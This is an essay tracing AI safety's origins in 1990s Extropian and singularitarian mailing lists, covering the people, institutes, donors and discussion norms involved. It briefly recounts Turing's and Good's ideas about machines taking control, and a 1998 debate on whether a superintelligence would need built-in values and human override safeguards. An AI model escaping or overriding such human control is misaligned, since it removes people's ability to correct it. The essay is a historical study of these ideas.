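# What AI Safety Inherited from 1990s Transhumanism

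## The 1990s Extropians and singularitarians, and how an inheritance can be shown

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and fixed intelligence. AI safety is a younger field of research on how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including causing human extinction. Much of it concerns alignment, or making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. During the 1990s, a small transhumanist circle centred on one email list argued about machines far cleverer than any human, and some of its members later founded or funded the first AI safety organisations.

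The circle had predecessors. In *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), the political theorists Bell and Taillandier start with J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, two British socialist scientists of the 1920s who wanted to remake human biology and abolish capitalism. After the Second World War, the movement's centre shifted to the United States and its politics shifted towards liberalism. An openly libertarian branch formed in California in the late 1980s.

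### The Extropians

In 1988 Max O'Connor and Tom W. Bell, two graduate students at the University of Southern California, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. O'Connor was a British philosopher and an advocate of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them). He renamed himself Max More as a reminder to keep improving, and Bell wrote as Tom Morrow. The magazine's title was a new word for the opposite of entropy. More defined it in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) as a measure of a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve.

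An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The sociologist James Hughes gives these dates in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), a paper that is both an early account of the movement's politics and an attack on its libertarian wing. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the institute's first conference, in 1994, and Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, gave it at the second.

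The list probably mattered more than the conferences. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), called it perhaps the most important thing the institute ran, and recalled that many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-nineties. He had belonged to the milieu, so he is not a neutral witness, though he conceded that the quality of the posts varied a good deal. He remembered the economist Robin Hanson, the programmer Hal Finney and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg as among the better regulars.

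AI was one of many things the Extropians hoped for. More's 1997 recruiting message, *Extropy Institute information*, listed the aims as longer life, greater intelligence, clearer thinking, a better-tuned psychology, moving off the planet and, last, artificial intelligence. The magazine covered smart drugs, artificial wombs, electronic money and nanotechnology (here, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule). The reading list in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* is similarly mixed, with Moravec's *Mind Children* (on intelligent machines), Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, which argues for a society without a state.

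Most Extropian writing was hostile to the state. In his message, More promised readers advice on how to abolish income tax and on how markets and voluntary associations might take over the useful functions of government. Tom Bell sketched a community called Extropia that would settle on the open sea, outside every jurisdiction. According to Bell and Taillandier, some Extropians would have kept a minimal state for money and policing, but most wanted private contracts to replace even the police and the army. Even libertarian political parties were too political for More. In a poll of the list in early 2002, reported by Hughes, 56% of respondents chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" as their politics. The figure is rough because respondents selected themselves, but the poll came after More had softened the official line by replacing the market-anarchist principle of "spontaneous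 order" with "open society".

"Dynamic optimism" was the third of the five Extropian Principles of the early 1990s. More described it as a rational, action-oriented optimism that rejects both blind faith and "stagnant pessimism". This raises the question of whether AI safety could have got its worries from such a culture. Hughes thought that list members generally dismissed talk of catastrophe, either because they took the dangers to be easy to fix or because the rewards seemed worth the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young list member who by then worked on AI full time, disagreed in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002). He pointed to an earlier debate about defences against "goo", runaway self-copying nanomachines, in which he could claim to have been the most worried person present. His example doesn't refute Hughes, since one unusually worried person is what we would expect if most of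 the others dismissed the danger. But it does show that list members discussed catastrophe and that at least one of them pressed the issue.

That exchange is also a typical example of how the culture worked. Hughes posted a draft, and the people he had written about criticized it line by line over email. The January 2002 draft traced the *roots* of belief in a coming "Singularity" to an ancient longing for apocalypse. By March, Hughes wrote only that the idea's *popularity* also stemmed from the appeal of apocalyptic visions. He did not change the charge about catastrophe.

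### The singularitarians and SL4

The singularitarians, an offshoot of the movement, took their name from the Singularity. In the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Hughes used "Singularity" loosely, for any abrupt rupture that new technologies might cause. Yudkowsky insisted on a narrower sense, the events that follow once greater-than-human intelligence exists in any form. The Extropians debated the idea with Vinge for two weeks in September 1998, and *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) preserves part of the argument. Finney opened by asking whether humans could understand posthumans at all.

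Singularitarians were transhumanists whose main goal was to create such an intelligence. They got their own list in April 1999, and Yudkowsky (1999) explained why in *LIST: Singularitarians*. He called the Extropians list "as much as anything, the original parent of this list", and relayed complaints that it had too little discussion of what to do now, no participants with the resources to do anything, and too many poor posts. In response, he would approve every member of the new list himself and relax the standards for anyone rich. He hoped to attract "Internet tycoons" and AI researchers.

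The charter may surprise readers who know Yudkowsky from his later warnings. He wrote that the members wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He ruled out discussing whether a future is desirable in principle and, with small exceptions, discussing ethics. He sent people who wanted to talk about either back to the Extropians.

Another list, SL4 (for "shock level four", on Yudkowsky's scale of how startling a futurist idea is), became the singularitarians' regular meeting place. When Yudkowsky (2002) announced its first live chat in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, he described the moderated list as "topic focus" rather than "free speech", with a preference for advanced topics over going through the basics again.

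In January 2002, Yudkowsky told Hughes that the singularitarians were entirely separate from the Extropians. He said that people interested in the Singularity were their own sector of transhumanism and included progressives such as the writer Damien Broderick and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. When Hughes suggested that the Singularity appealed to libertarians because it required no collective action, Yudkowsky asked what Hughes thought the staff of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found in 2000 to build such an AI, were doing, "knitting sweaters?" He had a point about the groups' aims, but they were much less separate in people and equipment. The charter of 1999 names a parent, and the SL4 chat, a month after the quarrel with Hughes, took place on a server that the Extropy Institute lent.

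### The World Transhumanist Association

Other members broke away over politics. Bostrom and the British utilitarian David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 by Bostrom's account, or in 1997 by Hughes's. They wanted an organisation for transhumanists of all political views, with academic respectability and distance from what critics saw as the cultishness of earlier gatherings.

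The association's Transhumanist Declaration, first drafted in 1999, differs from the Extropian Principles in ways that mattered later. It says that a disaster or war involving advanced technologies could lead to the extinction of intelligent life. It calls for forums where people can debate what to do, and for "a social order where responsible decisions can be implemented". It commits transhumanists to the well-being of all sentient beings, including artificial ones, and does not tie them to any political party. The accompanying questions and answers even suggested taxation and free public services if new technologies widened inequality more than a society would accept. Leading Extropians, including More, had contributed to both documents, so the break was one of emphasis as well as membership. After what Hughes calls a tense initial reception, the Extropy Institute became an affiliate of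 the WTA.

Hughes's 2002 paper is as much a strategy as a survey. Libertarian transhumanists, he argued, cared only for individual liberty, so they had nothing to say to people who feared that new technologies would be unsafe or would go only to the rich, and they had no interest in building solidarity between enhanced and ordinary humans. He thought a democratic transhumanism would answer those fears, and might win a mass following and political room for the technologies. The WTA had elected him its secretary after a meeting in 2001, so he was describing a rival. More's wife, the artist Natasha Vita-More, replied in a message under the same subject line (Vita-More, 2002). She objected to his claim that transhumanism had grown out of white, affluent, male American internet culture, and cited international thinkers of varied politics, beginning with the Iranian-American futurist FM-2030. She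 was right about the movement's longer ancestry, but the poll supports Hughes on the list of the 1990s.

### From the list to a field

The institutional steps from there to AI safety are few, and nobody disputes them.

- **2000:** Yudkowsky and others found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.
- **2005:** Bostrom becomes director of the new Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which lasts until 2024.
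- **2009:** LessWrong opens, a community blog about better reasoning. An early member, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, describes it as sponsored by Bostrom's institute and in effect "owned" by Yudkowsky.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which brings the subject to a wide public.
- **From about 2015:** machine learning researchers arrive in numbers, and so does money. Bell and Taillandier cite more than $300 million for AI safety since that year.

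Showing an inheritance takes more than a sequence of dates. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, tell nearly the same story, but they trace the early ideas from Alan Turing to Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil and then directly to the Singularity Institute, leaving out the Extropians. Bell and Taillandier trace the ideas through the Extropians. Both accounts have their facts right, but they differ on which earlier developments influenced the later ones.

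The ten cases below include an institute, a debate, a treaty proposal and a change of name. For each, the questions are what the 1990s version was, how it reached AI safety, and what became of it. Three tests then help distinguish inheritance from mere resemblance.

**Is there a traceable carrier?** A carrier is a person, text or donor that we can trace from the old milieu into the new field. Bostrom, who co-founded the WTA and then ran an Oxford institute, is an obvious one. But people don't keep every idea they were exposed to. Bostrom came out of an anti-state milieu and went on to write that states should coordinate against existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's potential. A shared member therefore shows that an idea could have been passed on. To show that it was, one wants the same idea in writing from both the milieu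 and the field. The surviving record is large. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* started from about 130,000 messages by some 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. But the subscribers had agreed to keep the earliest posts private, so an idea's absence from the public archive proves little about the first half of the decade.

The most famous idea of all, the intelligence explosion, had a source independent of the Extropians. I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the argument decades before they discussed it, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, though most later writers date the paper to 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting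 "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The premises don't determine how fast this would happen. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reprints an even gloomier passage from 1951, in which Turing expected machines to surpass human powers before long and at some stage to take control. The ideas of an intelligence explosion and of losing control to machines therefore both predate the transhumanists of the 1990s.

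The Extropians may still have been the route by which Good's idea reached AI safety. Vinge quoted Good in 1993, and the Extropians, Yudkowsky among them, argued with Vinge in 1998. Bostrom quoted the same passage from Good in 2005 but stopped just before the proviso about control. An independent source shows where an idea began, but not whether people in AI safety got it from that source. That depends on whether any of them came to it without going through the Extropians' mailing list.

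AI safety may resemble the Extropian movement because both attracted similar people. The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians, and AI safety also recruits from computing and philosophy. If people who go into computing tend to like long arguments from first principles and distrust officials, the two groups would resemble each other even if no one had ever moved from one to the other. Broad traits like these are therefore weak evidence of inheritance. An odd detail, such as a shared unusual phrase, is better evidence because two groups of programmers are unlikely to coin the same phrase separately.

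The evidence often supports both explanations. The LessWrong member mentioned above had founded a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, and he noticed "a very strong correlation" between interest in that idea and interest in the Singularity. That looks like a shared temperament. But in the same message he told his subscribers about the Singularity and about LessWrong, where he now spent most of his online discussion time.

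## The founders, donors and contacts of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky wanted internet entrepreneurs on his new list in 1999, and the Extropians list already had one, Brian Atkins. Both men had taken part in the Extropians list for several years and met there, according to *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article of the time on the Singularity Institute. In July 2000 they founded the institute in Atlanta with Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins, and the Atkinses supplied the first money.

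The article has no named author and reads as if a supporter wrote it, so I would not rely on it alone for how the founders met, but its account is plausible. According to the unsigned *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky sent his "Plan to Singularity" to the singularitarian list, the Extropians list and a third transhumanist list on 1 January 2000. The Extropians could read it almost seven months before the institute was founded. The institute told the tax authorities that its purpose was to create a "Friendly" AI, meaning a self-improving one designed from the start to be benevolent.

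For some years the institute stayed within the circles it came from. Its main donors in 2005 were transhumanists and futurists, and it sponsored the World Transhumanist Association's conferences in 2004 and 2005. It also drew on the Foresight Institute, a Palo Alto organisation concerned mostly with nanotechnology. Bostrom and Foresight's vice-president, Christine Peterson, became the first two members of the Singularity Institute's advisory board in October 2004. Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate of Foresight. In 2001 he announced on its website, in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, that supporters could now donate by cheque, credit card or PayPal.

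Few people donated to the Singularity Institute. A three-month appeal in 2004 raised $35,000, and the institute ended that year with about $32,000. The second figure comes from *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings. Until 2005, Yudkowsky was paid through research grants. According to the filings, no public funds went into these grants, because he was an officer of the institute. This is consistent with a private patron such as Atkins funding them, but doesn't prove it.

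### Thiel, Tallinn and the Singularity Summits

The institute moved to Silicon Valley in February 2005, where dozens of its donors and supporters already lived. Within a year it gained a much richer donor, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. He offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations in a drive that ran from December 2005 to February 2006, and he joined the advisory board before the drive ended.

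In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. *SIAI* reports that a handful of people supplied most of the revenue, contrary to its initial expectation of a broad base of small donors. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation*, a weaker source, says Thiel promised $200,000 in May 2007, half of a $400,000 matching fund. That is more than the filings show for the year, but both figures could be right if the drive fell short or some of the money arrived later.

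Thiel also helped the institute and Ray Kurzweil start the Singularity Summit. The first was a one-day meeting at Stanford in May 2006, and six more followed, one a year until 2012. The 2009 and 2011 summits were held in New York and the rest in the San Francisco Bay Area. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began to charge fees and accept sponsors, and by 2010 the event made a surplus. The institute sold the summit at the end of 2012, shortly before changing its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

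At the Summits, academics, investors and reporters who had never subscribed to the list heard its old subjects discussed. It is harder to tell how much the Summits persuaded anyone, since a speaker list shows only who had the chance to pick up the ideas. In correspondence published by Open Philanthropy (2011), the charity evaluator GiveWell told the institute that many impressive people had loose connections with it, such as speaking at a Summit, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

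Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa. In the winter of 2010–11, he and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 in gifts to the Singularity Institute. Tallinn then spent part of 2011 discussing the institute's merits with GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first telephone call. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. He has credited the Singularity Institute with shaping his views on AI.

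I know of no sign that Tallinn belonged to the 1990s lists, but he got his worries from people who had. He is in some ways a more telling example of this inheritance than Atkins, who already shared the list's enthusiasms when he funded the institute. The institute changed Tallinn's mind, and new institutions followed.

### Cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy

The sums grew a great deal after 2013. The totals below come from MIRI's *Top Contributors*, as of 30 April 2026. For active donors, they include matching funds their gifts attracted, so they overstate what some donors personally gave.

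| Donor | Gifts with a known year | Total by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Peter Thiel and the Thiel Foundation | 2006: match of up to $100,000; 2007: $125,000 | $1,627,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | 2010–11: match of up to $125,000, shared with Evans | $1,631,447 |
| Jed McCaleb, cryptocurrency developer | 2014: $500,000 in the currency XRP | $773,137 |
| Open Philanthropy | 2016: $500,000; 2017: $3.75 million; 2019: about $2.65 million; 2020: $7.7 million | $15,925,143 |
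| Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum | 2017: $763,970 in ether; 2021: a further gift | $5,411,216 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several years | $3,372,000 |

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell and spends mainly the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. For its 2019 grant, the *Timeline* lists $2,112,500, while Open Philanthropy lists $2,652,500 for a two-year grant that appears to be the same one. The higher figure is probably right, because adding it to the other grants in the table and $150,000 for a retraining project gives $14,752,500. That is close to the $14,758,050 in an earlier edition of MIRI's *Top Contributors* and fits the "over $14.7 million" that the institute had received from Open Philanthropy by July 2022.

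None of this money came from the 1990s lists. Open Philanthropy belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort. When Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the institute in 2016, it stated its disagreements with the institute's technical approach.

The Extropians' interest in digital cash seems to have had little to do with how the institute found its later donors. *Extropy* covered electronic money in the 1990s, and Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropian list, received the first Bitcoin payment in 2009. But Buterin, who made his fortune from Ethereum, was born in 1994, and the newer donors seem to have found the institute through its writing. At least four of the major donors of 2013 first came across it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had been on the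 list in the 1990s, so there is still a connection between the list and these donors, but it comes from his later work.

MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everyone who has given at least $500,000, apparently from largest donor to smallest. The first entry is an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave in 2018 and 2021. If so, this person gave more than Open Philanthropy. Two more anonymous Ethereum investors appear further down, for 2017 and 2026. Nobody outside the institute can say whether any of them read the Extropians list.

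The institute's published donor list includes only people who gave $5,000 or more and want to be named. Neither of the Atkinses, the institute's first patrons, is on it. A few people from the older transhumanist movement are listed with modest sums. The entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt gave $25,000, and Michael Roy Ames, who set up the institute's Canadian branch in 2004, gave $12,500.

Some of the new money has also gone to the old organisations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his grants, lists $769,000 for the Foresight Institute in 2026, plus smaller sums partly funded by Moskovitz.

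### From Peter Voss's company to DeepMind

Some people were also connected through employment. In the early 2000s Peter Voss, an entrepreneur and Extropian, ran a small company in Los Angeles that was trying to build a general artificial intelligence. Most researchers at the time thought the goal either hopeless or embarrassing. Shane Legg, a young computer scientist from New Zealand, worked for Voss. He had earlier worked for Ben Goertzel, who later became the Singularity Institute's director of research.

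Legg then took a doctorate and moved to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former games designer. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco that summer. Hassabis later said they used the occasion to get an introduction to Thiel, who became one of the company's first investors. Tallinn also invested. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

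Two of the institute's largest donors were also early backers of what became one of the world's leading AI laboratories. The laboratory's contacts with Oxford began just as early. In January 2011 Hassabis presented at the Winter Intelligence Conference, the Future of Humanity Institute's first conference explicitly about AI. The organisers circulated an early manuscript of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* there.

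Legg worked for Voss, but what he got from him is less clear. Legg has traced his belief that machines would reach human-level intelligence within a few decades to Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a popular book that anyone could have bought in 1999. His years with Goertzel and Voss may show only that a person who already held that belief had very few places to work on it. The money is firmer evidence, because few investors in 2010 would have listened to a plan to build general intelligence, and two who would were at the Summit.

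### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom brought the transhumanists' questions to Oxford, where he was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy by the early 2000s. In a 2002 paper in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he introduced the concept of existential risk, which later became central to much of AI safety. The World Transhumanist Association had founded the journal under the name *Journal of Transhumanism*.

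Bostrom's patron was James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology, written about the future and begun to give money away. Ough writes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom learned from a fellow philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin planned to fund future-minded research at Oxford, and then made his case to the university's development office. According to the institute's lore, Bostrom also sat next to Martin at a donors' dinner. In 2005 Martin gave the university more than £70 million, its largest donation up to then, and a small part of it paid for a few researchers for three years.

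One of Bostrom's first hires was his fellow Extropian Anders Sandberg, who arrived in January 2006. Robin Hanson and Eric Drexler, who came from the same circles, joined later, Hanson as a research associate and Drexler as a senior researcher. The Extropians had eagerly read Drexler's writings on nanotechnology.

According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), about 60% of the institute's funding between 2005 and 2016 came from the Oxford school that Martin had endowed, 20% from the reinsurance company Amlin, which wanted research on systemic risk in insurance, and 20% from private donors. Martin's school provided £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012 and another £1.2 million up to 2014. The institute was short of money in those years, and Sandberg recalled doing research that was less relevant to pay the bills.

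The Future of Humanity Institute first worked on the ethics of human enhancement. AI safety became a major focus only after Bostrom began writing a book on existential risk in 2009 and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. The institute's first technical AI safety researchers arrived in 2011 and 2012.

*Superintelligence* changed the institute's finances. Elon Musk praised the book and became a donor. In 2015 the institute's researchers won $1.8 million from a Future of Life Institute grants programme funded mostly by Musk, and the European Research Council awarded them €2 million. Open Philanthropy gave the institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. At its peak, just before the pandemic, the institute had about 40 staff.

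The Future of Humanity Institute never managed to spend a large part of its 2018 grant. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

Each side blamed the other. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", and staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it had once taken to get a small grant into their account. Others put some of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there before becoming the founding director of its Cambridge counterpart, wrote that it had constantly suffered badly for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a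 letter saying that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Most of what we know comes from the institute's former staff, because the head of the faculty declined to speak to Ough and the university offered only a general statement.

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom learned that a critic, Émile Torres, was about to publish an email Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996. In it he had asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. Bostrom published the email himself with an apology, which some of his colleagues thought insensitive. Oxford suspended him, investigated, and told him in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere.

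The email episode did further damage to an institute that was already in trouble. The email can't have started the decline, because the freeze came more than two years earlier. The decision not to renew contracts came within months of the investigation, which at least suggests a connection. But the university told Bostrom that the email had nothing to do with the closure and that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute, and I have seen no evidence to the contrary.

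### Which institutions depended on the old circles

The table sets out the main links. "None known" in the second column means no known trace of the person in the 1990s circles.

| Person | Place in the early circles | Later institution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropians list; founder of the singularitarian list | Singularity Institute, co-founder | Strong: his own posts and plans |
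| Brian Atkins | Extropians list | Singularity Institute, co-founder and first funder | Fair: the meeting rests on *Yudkowsky* |
| Nick Bostrom | Extropians list; co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association | Future of Humanity Institute, founder | Strong: his own history, his papers and the 1996 email |
| Anders Sandberg | Extropians list | Future of Humanity Institute, researcher from 2006 | Strong: Bostrom's recollections and Ough |
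| Robin Hanson | Extropians list | Future of Humanity Institute, research associate | Strong: list posts and Sandberg |
| Shane Legg | Employee of the Extropian Peter Voss | DeepMind, co-founder | Fair for the contact, weak for its influence |
| Peter Thiel | None known | Donor to the Singularity Institute; investor in DeepMind | Strong for the money |
| Jaan Tallinn | None known | Donor to the Singularity Institute; co-founder of two further institutes | Strong: donor records and his own account |

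The Singularity Institute would almost certainly not have existed without the mailing lists. Its founders met there, its plan circulated there, and its early donors were the kind of people who subscribed. It is also hard to imagine another group in 2000 setting up a charity to build a benevolent superintelligence.

The Future of Humanity Institute is a slightly weaker case. Martin intended to pay for research on the future at Oxford whether or not Bostrom asked him, so some institute would have received the money. Without Bostrom, it probably would not have focused on human extinction and machine superintelligence. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how states and companies should manage the technology, began as a team inside Bostrom's institute and left the university in 2021, so it has the same dependence.

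The case is weaker still for the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. Tallinn's role in both is well documented, but so are the roles of people with no Extropian past. The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, had published a book in 2003 about the chances of civilisation surviving the century. Something like the centre might have appeared without Tallinn, though perhaps later and with less focus on AI. DeepMind's founders might also have found other investors. Without Thiel and Tallinn, the company would have had less money in 2011, and I don't know whether it would have lasted long enough for Google to buy it.

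Several of the most prominent people who now warn about AI built their careers outside this network. Stuart Russell of Berkeley came to the subject from inside AI research. In the 1995 first edition of the standard AI textbook, which he co-wrote, he was already asking what would happen if the field succeeded. But some of the answers he considered came from people whose ideas grew out of the transhumanist mailing lists. The textbook's third edition, in 2009, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI, and in 2013 Russell gave the keynote at a conference that Bostrom's institute hosted in Oxford.

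Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, began warning publicly about the dangers of AI in 2023. Both said the surprising abilities of the latest language models had prompted them. This is the best evidence that the worry can arise without the Extropians or their mailing list, but by then the institutes that took such warnings seriously, and the people who staffed them, had been in place for years.

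## Discussion norms from the Extropians list to LessWrong

The founders who came from the Extropians list carried over its style of argument. Gordon Worley, who joined the list in the late 1990s, watched that style move from one site to the next. He thinks nanobots or cryonics drew him in. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, he describes following Yudkowsky's circle to SL4, where members argued over whether human-level AI would be dangerous by default. SL4 grew quiet after a couple of years, and its regulars moved to a live chat channel, which also faded. Overcoming Bias, a blog started in 2006, brought the circle back together. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for it, and in 2008 they used it to debate how suddenly AI would take off.

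LessWrong launched in February 2009. It took over Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias essays, now known as the Sequences, and let registered readers write posts and vote on other people's. Activity later moved to local meetups and personal blogs, and Worley remembers little on the site except links and a few people trying to keep it running. A rebuilt version, LessWrong 2.0, revived it, and in 2018 the same team opened the AI Alignment Forum for technical research. Anyone can read the forum, but only approved members can post directly.

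Worley wrote from memory and admits he is unsure who was on which list. The archived messages are better evidence, though for years they were hard to find because the site's settings blocked search engines. A LessWrong member later announced a searchable copy in a comment on Muehlhauser's timeline. It included messages from 1996 and 1997, which Muehlhauser had thought were private.

### An argument from December 1998

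One archived thread concerns whether people should try to give a superintelligence human values. Yudkowsky had argued that people ought to bring about the Singularity whatever the right morality turned out to be. One of his premises was that nobody knows the objective morality, so people can only assign probabilities to moral claims. On 4 December 1998, Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, called this premise false. He wrote that people may be unsure of the details and still know that it is wrong to torture innocents for a little fun. They might also know that people now alive should get the chance to survive. In that case timing matters, and he would postpone the Singularity by a year if that greatly improved everyone's chances.

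Yudkowsky replied point by point three hours later. He gave at least a 90% probability that such torture was "not right", and added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer. He did not want to wait, because he thought that the longer the Singularity took, the more likely humanity was to wipe itself out first. He argued that if saving the people now alive was moral, a superintelligence would work that out, so he saw no reason to impose human guesses on it.

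In his next message, Bostrom distinguished recognising what is good from being motivated to do it, which Yudkowsky had conflated. A very intelligent being should be able to recognise what is good but might not be motivated to act on it, just as some very intelligent humans are wicked. Bostrom therefore wanted to build in a strong drive to follow a moral system that valued human survival. Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that any mistake in the values people wrote down might grow as the AI did, and that a clumsy definition of "human" could condemn people to endless lives they were forbidden to change or leave. He wanted an AI that looked for correct answers instead. He gave such coercive values a 1% chance of producing a paradise where the alternative was extermination, then divided that by 100 to account for the difficulty of imposing the same values on enhanced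 humans, which left one chance in 10,000.

Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that the task was to define a moral system that places great value on our survival, then give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He admitted that a mistake could lead to our extinction, but he thought safeguards, such as a clause letting humans overrule the other laws by democratic decision, would reduce the risk. He hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence. He proposed that they agree to disagree on whether it would be immoral to favour human survival.

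Yudkowsky later came to agree with much of this. In a series of posts on Overcoming Bias in September 2008, he described his younger self as a technophile who had been raised to distrust people who feared new technology, and who admired intelligence so much that he expected goodness to come with it. He rejected that inference and the plan to build a superintelligence first and let it discover morality. He had realised that an AI built his way could have killed everyone, and that nothing in nature would have prevented it. He still hoped for most of what the Extropians hoped for. Bostrom's messages may have had little to do with the change, which came some years after them.

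The question returned to LessWrong in October 2023, when AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. He understood Yudkowsky's institute to have expected great difficulty in putting human values into a form a machine could use, so he thought its researchers should now be less worried. Yudkowsky replied that he had long expected a powerful AI to know what people want, and that the hard part was getting it to want the same things. Bostrom had drawn a similar distinction in arguing against him twenty-five years earlier.

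In both exchanges, participants quote each other's claims and answer them in public within days, and nobody wins a point by citing a degree or a job title. By 2023, though, readers could vote on each comment, and participants could test some of their claims on a working system.

### Strange claims and shock levels

Many Extropians did not count it against an idea if most people found it absurd or offensive. In September 1999 the programmer Lee Daniel Crocker listed some of the things they questioned, including ageing, death, God and centralised control, and warned the list to expect anger in response. He did not treat that anger as evidence for or against the Extropians' views.

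Yudkowsky's scale of "future shock levels" was meant to rank people by the technology they were comfortable with, from 0 for the technology of the day to 4 for the Singularity. Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* told readers they had probably found their level if the ones below it seemed boring and the ones above it seemed flaky. The institute said it was not endorsing any level as correct, but it recommended the scale as a tool for spreading ideas and suggested rewording level 4 to make it friendlier to newcomers.

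By October 2000 Yudkowsky was complaining that nearly everyone used shock levels to describe what fascinated them, though he had meant them to describe what no longer shocked them. The misuse was predictable, because a scale with the Singularity at the top encourages people to aim for a higher level. It also makes disbelief look like shock, although someone can contemplate a technology calmly and still think it won't work. A later LessWrong post, *Shock Levels are Point Estimates*, argues that the scale works only if each futurist imagines a single future. If futurists spread their probabilities over many futures, an ignorant one would consider some possible technologies too unlikely and some impossible ones too likely, so learning more would not steadily lead people to expect more technology. The post exempts level 4, because that level concerns the consequences of one technology, superhuman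 intelligence.

The rule about strange claims lasted better than the scale. In August 2025 Zack Davis, who had met the circle at an Overcoming Bias meetup in 2008, defended the rule in an email to Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter writing a book about the community. Metz had been struck by how much belief in the Singularity resembled religion. Davis answered that a claim's resemblance to a religious story has no bearing on whether it is true. He wrote that someone who expects AI progress to stall is also making an uncertain argument about the future and should meet the same standard as someone who expects it to continue.

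Because of this rule, AI risk got a hearing when few academics would discuss it, but so did other ideas, including the claims about race in Bostrom's 1996 email. The rule works best on claims that people can check. When an argument is a chain of plausible steps about machines nobody has built, it may contain a flaw that readers haven't found yet, and sometimes the only sign of that flaw is that the conclusion seems absurd.

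### Crocker's rules

Someone who declares "Crocker's rules" gives everyone else permission to be blunt with them. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *Crocker's Rules* that if other people's words offended him, it was his own fault. He thought this benefited him because people could tell him unpleasant truths as quickly as possible. He also hoped the practice would spread and drive out a "sick culture" of manners that he thought rested on dominance and fear.

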